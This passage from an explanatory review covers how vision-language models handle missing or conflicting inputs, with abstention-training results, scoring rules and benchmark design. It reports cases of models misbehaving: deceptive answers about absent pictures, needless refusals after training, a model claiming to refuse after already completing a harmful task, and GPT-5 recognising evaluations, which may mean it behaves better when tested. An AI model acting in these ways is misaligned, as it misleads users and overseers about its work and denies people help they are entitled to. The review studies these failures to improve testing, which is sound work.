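These are averages of the results for each task. They are a better guide than the headline gain in detection, which is 97.56% in the abstract of Hsieh and colleagues' paper but 58.89% in the paper's entry on the publisher's website.

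The model didn't learn to reject everything. It completed 92% of valid instructions to slide a block, its best task, and completing an instruction requires accepting it, so it must have accepted at least that many. We can't tell how often it accepted valid instructions to close a jar, because it never completed that task. It still scored 50% overall there, because half the score came from handling false instructions.

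The detection rate may also have been perfect partly because the tasks were predictable. If a scene with a jar nearly always comes with the instruction to close the jar, a model can reject an instruction about a safe without checking whether a safe is present. Such a model would also reject valid but unusual requests. Testing it on objects that are present but seldom requested would show whether it does this. The experiment also used one random seed and short, formulaic instructions, and Hsieh and colleagues haven't shown that the skill carries over to a real robot.

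*VLN-NF* (2026) sends simulated robots to find objects that aren't there, and a robot can establish that an object is missing only by exploring. Simply adding a "not found" action to an existing system could make the robot give up before it had searched properly.

### Teaching a model to abstain

Ahmed and colleagues trained VLMs to decline when the picture can't support an answer. They paired each of 3,000 questions with four pictures: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of another kind. The models were supposed to answer only when given the right picture.

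They applied the method to ten models, some of them several times with different random seeds. Before training, the models answered 45 to 88% of questions about blank or wrong pictures as if the picture supported the answer. After training, they did so for 3 to 18%. Another AI model judged the responses, and human checks suggest it counted too many failures, so the true rates are probably lower.

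The improvement came with needless refusals. Over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of valid pictures for which the model failed to answer rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, with individual runs ranging from 3.5% to 25%. In one run of InternVL3-8B, the share reached 44% and accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. Because results can vary this much between runs, a single run is a poor basis for judging a method like this.

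To find out which examples mattered, Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets:

| Training examples | Answered despite a blank or wrong picture | Declined a valid picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Valid pictures only | 96.4% | 0% |
| Valid pictures, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| A dataset that includes false premises about valid pictures | 73.9% | 1.4% |
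| Valid and blank pictures | 61.1% | 0% |
| Valid, blank and both kinds of wrong picture | 6.1% | 22.2% |

The third and fourth rows show that learning to reject one kind of fault barely helps a model reject another. A model that has learned to reject questions about absent objects may still describe a picture it never received. Training on blank pictures solved the problem for blank pictures, but the model still answered 92% of the questions about wrong pictures.

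Much of the rise in the second row may come from the model learning to give short answers. Telling the untrained model to answer directly also raised its rate, from 45% to 90%. The refusal examples in the next two rows helped somewhat compared with the second row.

Transfer between subjects was much better. When Ahmed and colleagues left one of their ten subject areas out of training, the model did nearly as well on it as when they included it. A developer should therefore worry more about covering every kind of fault than every subject.

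The trained model also refused to answer more often as Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid pictures, with its refusal rate rising from 22% to 75%. Refusing more as pictures get blurrier is the right direction, but 22% is too high for clear pictures in most uses. Developers can reduce refusals after training by lowering the score of the token that begins a refusal. In one run, this cut needless refusals from 29% to 10%, while the model still answered only about 10% of the questions about blank or wrong pictures.

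### A scoring rule for answering or abstaining

Training needs to reward abstaining when the model is unsure and answering when it isn't. A simple rule gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away *k* points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If the model has a probability *p* of being right:

expected score for answering = *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) = (1 + *k*)*p* − *k*

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*).

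| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The first row describes most of the training above, in which a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, so guessing always gives a better expected score. A developer can set *k* according to how serious a mistake would be, choosing a small value for sorting holiday photos and a large one for reporting that a bus's signals are off.

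A model that always abstains scores zero, so refusing everything isn't the best strategy. But if the developer adds a bonus *r* for abstaining, the confidence threshold for answering rises to (*k* + *r*)/(1 + *k*). With *k* at 9, a bonus of half a point raises the threshold from 90% to 95%, and with a bonus of 1 point, answering never scores better than abstaining. A bonus can still make sense for correctly identifying a blank picture, but not for abstaining in general.

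GRPO can lower the confidence threshold set by the rewards when it divides by their standard deviation. Suppose a right answer gets 1, a wrong answer gets −9 and abstaining gets 0, so the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. Suppose also that it can't tell two photographs apart, and "four" is right for one and wrong for the other. For each, it answers "four" half the time and abstains half the time. GRPO turns the first photograph's rewards of 1 and 0 into +1 for answering and −1 for abstaining, and the second's rewards of −9 and 0 into −1 and +1. The penalty for a wrong answer now counts no more than the reward for a right one, so the threshold falls to 50%. Leaving out the division restores the 90% threshold. This follows from the arithmetic, but how much it matters in a full training run is untested.

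The rule can also cover questions. Suppose that asking reduces the score by *c* and the reply always leads to the right answer, so the model scores 1 − *c*. The model should answer without asking only if *p* is above 1 − *c*/(1 + *k*). With *k* at 9 and *c* at 0.2, that is 98%. *c* should be higher when the person has a poor view of the situation, because the reply may be wrong, or when they are slow to respond. If *c* is set too high just to make the model less annoying, the model will act on doubtful assumptions. This may have happened when Anthropic penalised unnecessary questions in training Claude Mythos 5.

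### A training mix

If every passage in the training data is false, a model scores best by never giving the answer a passage supports. It would then do worse when the document is accurate and the picture is blurred. In that situation, falling back on the picture lowered InternVL3's score by 53 points. The training data therefore needs both true and false passages, each kind paired with both clear and blurred pictures, and a passage's style should not reveal whether it is true.

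Ye and colleagues' caption experiment complicates this, because a model that can rely on accurate text has less incentive to use the picture. One solution is to first train the model on pictures without text, then add passages later. Another is to make the passages wrong often enough that the model does better by checking them against the picture.

Staged conflicts can also distort the model's expectations. If half the dogs in training have five legs, the murky photograph that favours five legs by 20 to 1 makes the model 95% confident in "five". In the archive, where only 2% of the dogs have five legs, it should be 29% confident. The scoring rule doesn't prevent this error, because 95% is the right confidence for the training set. Developers could finish training on a set with realistic proportions, or correct the model's log-odds for the difference in proportions.

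This mix tries to guard against these faults:

| Examples | Response to reward | Fault it guards against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and valid instructions | Answer or act | Needless refusals | Ye and colleagues kept ordinary accuracy with two-thirds ordinary data |
| Twin pictures that differ in one detail | Answer from the picture | Answering from habit | Ye and colleagues, on plots only |
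| Blank and wrong pictures | Abstain | Describing what isn't there | Ahmed and colleagues, with many needless refusals |
| False instructions, paired with valid ones for the same scene | Report the problem and suggest an alternative | Doing the usual task regardless | Hsieh and colleagues, in simulation |
| Unusual but valid instructions | Act | Rejecting whatever is unfamiliar | Untested |
| True and false passages with clear and blurred pictures | Follow the better source | Ignoring all text or trusting all of it | Untested |
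| Unclear requests, with helpers of varying reliability | Ask only when the reply is worth the cost | Asking too often or too seldom | Untested |

Ordinary examples could make up two-thirds of the mix. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, a mix with one-third plots produced more than 80% of the gain from training on plots alone. The model trained on this mix scored 52% on ordinary questions, about the same as before training, while training on plots alone lowered the score to 42%. Training on ordinary questions alone raised it to 55%, so using the mix meant losing some of that improvement. Each figure comes from a single run with one kind of staged example. No one has tested how to divide the staged third among six kinds, or whether they would interfere with one another.

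## Testing how a model responds to a conflict

The simplest way to test whether a model uses a picture is to remove it. A model that relies on the picture should then do much worse or, better still, report that there isn't one. Many leading models have done badly on this test.

### Questions about pictures that aren't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models with no picture attached. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing pictures more than 60% of the time on average. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. The researchers call this a mirage. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90 to 100% for most of them.

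In medicine, the mirages tended towards serious disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times about each of five kinds of medical image, and its most common diagnoses included heart attacks and skin cancer. Their prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, but hospital software could easily do the same after a failed upload.

Next, they gave four models the questions from six public benchmarks without the pictures. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy. Guessing accounts for some of this. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, and a model that gets 75% right with the pictures would keep two-thirds of its accuracy by tossing a coin. The models also differed widely. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, the paper's counts imply that GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its accuracy and Gemini 3 Pro only 47%.

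For their most striking result, they took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from a benchmark called ReXVQA, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck can't explain this. The model had learned how the benchmark's questions and answers go together, which the radiologists had no chance to do, so the result is evidence about ReXVQA and not about reading X-rays. A hospital that chose a system by its ReXVQA score could get one that had never used an X-ray.

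### Guessing, and a cleaned benchmark

To find questions a model can answer without the image, benchmark designers often tell it that the image is missing and ask it to guess. They then discard the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues found that this method misses many such questions. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried when they told it to guess than when they left out the image without comment. On one benchmark with 30 subjects, it scored lower in 23 and higher in 5 when told to guess.

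They suggest that a model draws on hidden patterns when it answers as if there were a picture, but not when it is told to guess. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the instruction to guess also included a request to write out reasons, which could have changed the model's answers. Either way, a designer should also test the model by removing the picture without telling it.

Their own remedy, B-Clean, does this with every model in a comparison and discards each question that any model answers correctly. The table shows accuracy with pictures before and after cleaning.

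| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76% → 67% | 68% → 68% | 81% → 73% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (clinical images) | 514 of 2,000 | 66% → 41% | 66% → 39% | 78% → 52% |
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 240 of 1,042 | 62% → 15% | 64% → 22% | 69% → 23% |

B-Clean removed about three-quarters of the questions, but many of those may have been sound. If three models each guessed at random and independently from five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, and B-Clean would discard them all. Asadi and colleagues also report that cleaning made GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swap places in the rankings on two benchmarks, but the two models were only one or two points apart on the cleaned sets, a gap that could be due to chance.

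The cleaned sets are useful here because they contain only questions that the models got wrong without the picture, so a model that sticks to its expectation will score close to zero. GPT-5.1 scored 15% on MicroVQA, slightly below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, which hints that it sometimes repeated its wrong expectation even when it had the picture.

Any public benchmark is likely to end up in training data. Just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy when it was given no pictures, so Asadi and colleagues recommend benchmarks that are private or change often.

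### What developers have reported

In a test reported in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI removed the pictures from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and counted how often a model's response was deceptive. The rate was 87% for o3 and 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar cases by removing an image or something else the task needed and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task.

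The improvement didn't last. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave these results for two newer reasoning models:

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered about a missing chart, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Answered about a missing chart, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Deceptive responses in ordinary use | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The first two rows count attempts to answer, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 9%. OpenAI attributes part of the rise to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which leave a model no way to report that the chart is missing. GPT-5.2 gave the format priority. This is a reasonable explanation for the first row, but the rate also rose by 20 points when the format was lenient.

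The result in the last row moved in the opposite direction. A developer would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was more honest from ordinary use alone, but less honest from missing charts alone.

Anthropic runs a broader test of missing inputs. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its April 2026 system card, Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing content in 93.8% of 500 prompts that lacked an attachment or had an unfilled placeholder. The best earlier Claude model did so in 80.8%. In another 500 prompts, the task needed a tool that the model didn't have. Mythos Preview didn't pretend otherwise in 84.8% of them, compared with 26% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that this model is less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs.

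A model can pass all these tests and still handle conflicts badly. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a model to reject blank pictures, it still answered nearly all the questions paired with the wrong picture. When a picture is present, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model used it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) addresses this by comparing each answer with the one the model gives without a picture. But this comparison is informative only if the picture should change the answer. A model asked how many legs an ordinary dog has may answer "four" both times, even if it counted the legs in the picture.

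### Crossing the image with the text

A fuller test would vary the picture and the text independently. In the photo archive, for example, a tester could take clear and badly faded photographs of buses and pair each with a true or false catalogue entry for the bus's colour. Suppose a model names the colour correctly 95% of the time from a clear photograph and 40% from a faded one. The table shows how often three fixed policies would be right.

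| Photograph | Entry | Always follow the photograph | Always follow the entry | Follow the photograph only if it is clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | True | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Clear | False | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| Faded | True | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Faded | False | 40% | 0% | 0% |

A model that always follows the entry is wrong when the photograph is clear and the entry is false, and one that always follows the photograph is usually wrong when the photograph is faded and the entry is true. If half the photographs are clear and 80% of the entries are true, always following the photograph is right 67.5% of the time, and always following the entry is right 80% of the time. Following the photograph when it is clear and the entry when the photograph is faded is right 87.5% of the time.

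The best policy gets nothing right in the last row. It can't do better there, because an unreadable photograph doesn't show whether the entry is false. Scoring that row separately would penalise a model for making the best use of the information it had, so the score should average over all the rows, weighting each by how often it occurs in practice.

The tester should also tell the model about the entry's source. If an archivist who is right 95% of the time wrote the entry, the model should rely on it when the photograph is faded. If the source is right only a third of the time, the model should abstain or ask. A model that responds the same way to both sources is ignoring their reliability, even if its average accuracy is good.

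The tester should also record how the model answers when given each source alone, vary which source comes first, and include swapped pairs like Basavaraj and Chandel's.

### Giving credit for hedging

Tests also need to let models answer in their own words, which makes grading harder. Ahmed and colleagues use another AI model as the judge and give it a caption of the picture the tested model actually received, so that an accurate description of a wrong picture doesn't count as a failure. Even people find some of these responses hard to grade. Two annotators disagreed on 13 of 140 responses to blank pictures, but on 46 of 140 responses to wrong pictures of the same kind.

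For hedges, the tester can ask for a probability and apply a penalty:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 80% of the time has an average penalty of 0.16 if it always states 80% confidence, 0.20 if it states 100% and 0.25 if it states 50%. It therefore gets the lowest average penalty by stating its real chance of being right.

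This matters because models don't always report their doubts. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it had found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

### Counting needless questions

A model could do well on the faded photographs by asking about everything. The test therefore needs plenty of ordinary tasks, in which the picture is clear, the text is true and the instruction makes sense. A question is needless if no reply would change the best response, so a tester can calculate two rates:

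needless question rate = (tasks where the model asked needlessly) ÷ (tasks that needed no question)

missed question rate = (tasks where the model should have asked but didn't) ÷ (tasks that needed a question)

A test of when a model asks questions should measure both needless and missed questions, because a model that always asks has a needless question rate of 100% and one that never asks has a missed question rate of 100%. Tests of abstention need the same two rates, and Ahmed and colleagues measured both.

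An overall score can hide a large change in how often a model asks for information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 seeks much less context than GPT-5.2 did on HealthBench, a set of conversations about health. GPT-5.4's answers were more precise when the person had already supplied enough information, but it did worse when information may have been missing. Its overall score was 62.6%, compared with 63.3% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI also tracks "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in simulated replies to real conversations and classifies it as a form of deception.

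Owners also differ on which confirmations are needless. OpenAI, for example, lets developers set their own rules for when GPT-5.4 must confirm an action on a computer. A test of when a model asks for confirmation should therefore state such a rule and vary it.

### A more accurate model that scores worse

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally. To weight them by harm instead, a tester can give each outcome a penalty, multiply it by the number of times the outcome occurs, and add up the results. In this invented test, two driving models each meet 1,000 stopped school buses, half of which have active signals. The penalty is 1,000 for a wrong pass and 1 for a needless wait, as before, and 0.4 for a question.

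| Outcome | Cost of each | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision without asking | 0 | 990 | 850 |
| Right decision after asking | 0.4 | 0 | 100 |
| Needless wait | 1 | 5 | 49 |
| Wrong pass | 1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | | 99% | 95% |
| Total cost | | 5,005 | 1,089 |

Model A is right more often than Model B and makes no requests for help, but its mistakes do almost five times as much harm. The exact weight given to a wrong pass makes little difference, because Model B does better overall as long as a wrong pass is more than 21 times as bad as a needless wait.

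The mix of cases in the test matters more. If only a tenth of the stopped buses on real roads had active signals, the tester should count each of those cases at a fifth of its weight and each of the others at 1.8 times. Assuming that Model B's questions were evenly split between the two kinds of bus, Model B would then score better only if a wrong pass were more than about 149 times as bad as a needless wait.

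The totals are also unreliable because they are based on only six wrong passes. If the two models were equally likely to make this mistake, six wrong passes would still split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time by chance. A tester should therefore include far more of the dangerous cases than occur in real life and correct for the difference afterwards.

Anthropic saw a similar result in a real evaluation that used factual questions without pictures. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers, but also more wrong ones. When Anthropic subtracted wrong answers from right ones, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower, by less than the margin of error. This is the abstention scoring rule with a penalty of one point, and a larger penalty would have put Mythos 5.1 further behind.

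### Models that recognise a test

A picture of a five-legged dog or a blank picture looks like a test. If a model has learned that testers often use such pictures, it may examine them more carefully than it would while sorting holiday photos.

*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed it knew it was in an alignment evaluation in 14% of samples and reasoned about how it would be graded in 48%. Apollo Research therefore can't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in its tests than elsewhere. But within individual test environments, Apollo Research found no consistent link between this awareness and how often the model deceived. These tests weren't about pictures, and the count would miss any awareness the model didn't write down.

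Testers can make conflicts harder to recognise by scattering a few among hundreds of ordinary tasks. They can also start from real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI took people's anonymised conversations with GPT-5.2 and had the new model write a new final reply to each. The same method would work for conflicts if testers altered one picture or sentence in a conversation.

### Words that differ from actions

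A test that grades only a model's final message can record a refusal even though the model has already done the task. Anthropic had one model screen 1,000 transcripts of tests of Claude Mythos Preview, and its researchers then reviewed 20 by hand. In five of those 20, Mythos Preview had worked on a task with a harmful goal, submitted an effective answer and only then said that it refused to take part.

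The opposite mistake is to infer that an agent refused a task because it did not succeed. Hou and colleagues guard against this with paired robot runs. In any test, evaluators should record what the agent did and grade that separately from what it wrote.

### Helpers who are wrong

A test that lets the model ask questions needs a helper to answer them. If the helper is always right, the model does best by copying every reply, so even a model that would have driven past the bus in Austin gets full marks. If the helper is always wrong, like the supposed radiologist in Roy and colleagues' experiment, the best strategy is to ignore every reply.

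The test therefore needs helpers that differ in accuracy, and the model needs some way to tell them apart, such as a record of their past answers or a description of what they can see. One helper should see only the images the model sees, to test whether the model counts the same evidence twice. Switch metrics like those for chest X-rays can then show whether the model gives up correct answers more readily for a more accurate helper than for a less accurate one.

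### Conflicts that appear midway

In most tests, the conflict is present from the start. In longer tasks, it may appear after the agent has made progress, when stopping means abandoning a plan. Anthropic's replays of its cybersecurity incidents suggest that timing matters, since one model was much slower to end a broken task once it had begun to debate whether its surroundings were real.

Two of OpenAI's tests come close to measuring this. In one, every call to a browsing tool returns an error, and GPT-5.2 responded deceptively 9.1% of the time, about the same as GPT-5.1. In the other, the coding tasks are impossible, and the rate rose from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 to 25.6% for GPT-5.2. When a task didn't match the code provided, GPT-5.2 tended to write a new codebase from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign because the model was making an honest attempt. It is still a poor response to a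 false premise, since a person who had opened the wrong project would rather be told before the model starts writing.

To measure the effect of timing, a tester could record the model doing an ordinary task, change one observation at the second, twentieth or two-hundredth step, and let the model continue from there. If it reports the change less often at later steps, its progress on the task is making it less likely to report conflicts.

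### Parts that existing tests leave out

Several published tests cover part of this design. The last column lists what each lacks, though other benchmarks may fill some of the gaps.

| Part of the design | Closest test | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Clear or degraded pictures with true or false text | Basavaraj and Chandel | Documents of known reliability, and a chance to ask |
| Ordinary tasks alongside faulty ones | Ahmed and colleagues, Hou and colleagues | A helper who can answer questions |
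| Errors weighted by cost | Anthropic's right-minus-wrong score | Different costs for different mistakes |
| Helpers who are sometimes wrong | Roy and colleagues | Helpers who are also sometimes right |
| Conflicts that appear midway | OpenAI's broken browsing tool | Pictures, and control over when the conflict appears |
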